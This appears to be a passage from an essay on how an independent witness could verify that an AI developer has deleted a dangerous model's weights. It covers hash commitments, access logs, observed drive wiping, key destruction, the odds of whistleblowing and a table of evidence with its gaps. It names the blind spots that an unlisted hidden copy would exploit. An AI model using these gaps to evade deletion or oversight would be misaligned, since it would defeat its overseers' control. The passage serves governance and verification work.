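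In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on opaque judgement to develop safety standards, and notes that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A claim to have wiped specific copies of a file with a given hash is much easier to check. The witness could publish most of its evidence, so readers would need to rely less on its judgement.

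### The copy that nobody listed

None of this can rule out an unlisted copy, and searching drives at random wouldn't help much. If a data centre had 5,000 drives and one secretly held the model, a witness who examined 300 would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

People may be a better source of evidence. Baker and colleagues, in their study of international AI agreements, separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence can help with both. Whistleblower programmes need no complex new technology, but they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If ten employees knew about a hidden copy and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

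$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If only two knew, it would be about 10 per cent. A careful cheat would therefore tell as few people as possible.

The developer should also let the witness come back after the deletion. The witness could privately interview the staff who handled the weights, examine machines that appear in the old logs, and hash any suspicious file that turns up. Each check that finds nothing should lower suspicion slightly. But nobody can run or hash the model once it has been deleted, so before the deletion starts, the witness needs to collect evidence of what the model was.

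| Evidence | When to collect it | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights from the end of training or testing | Before | Which file was the model | Whether altered versions exist |
| Storage inventory and access logs | Before; afterwards only if the developer kept them | Where the known copies are, and who could have made others | Copying that bypassed the logs |
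| Answers to test questions | Before | That the files contain the dangerous model | Whether other files contain it too |
| Commitment to the list | Before | That the developer has not changed its account | Whether the account was complete |
| Observed wiping, with checks of the drives | During | That the listed drives no longer hold the model | Drives outside the list |
| Observed destruction of keys | During | That the encrypted copies are unreadable | Other copies of the key, and unencrypted copies |
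| Signed record and drive certificates | Only after | Who did and saw what, and when | Whether the signatories told the truth |
| Later interviews and whistleblower reports | Only after | Whether staff know of a surviving copy | Secrets that very few people share |
| Discovery of a surviving copy | Only after | That the deletion was incomplete | How many other copies exist |
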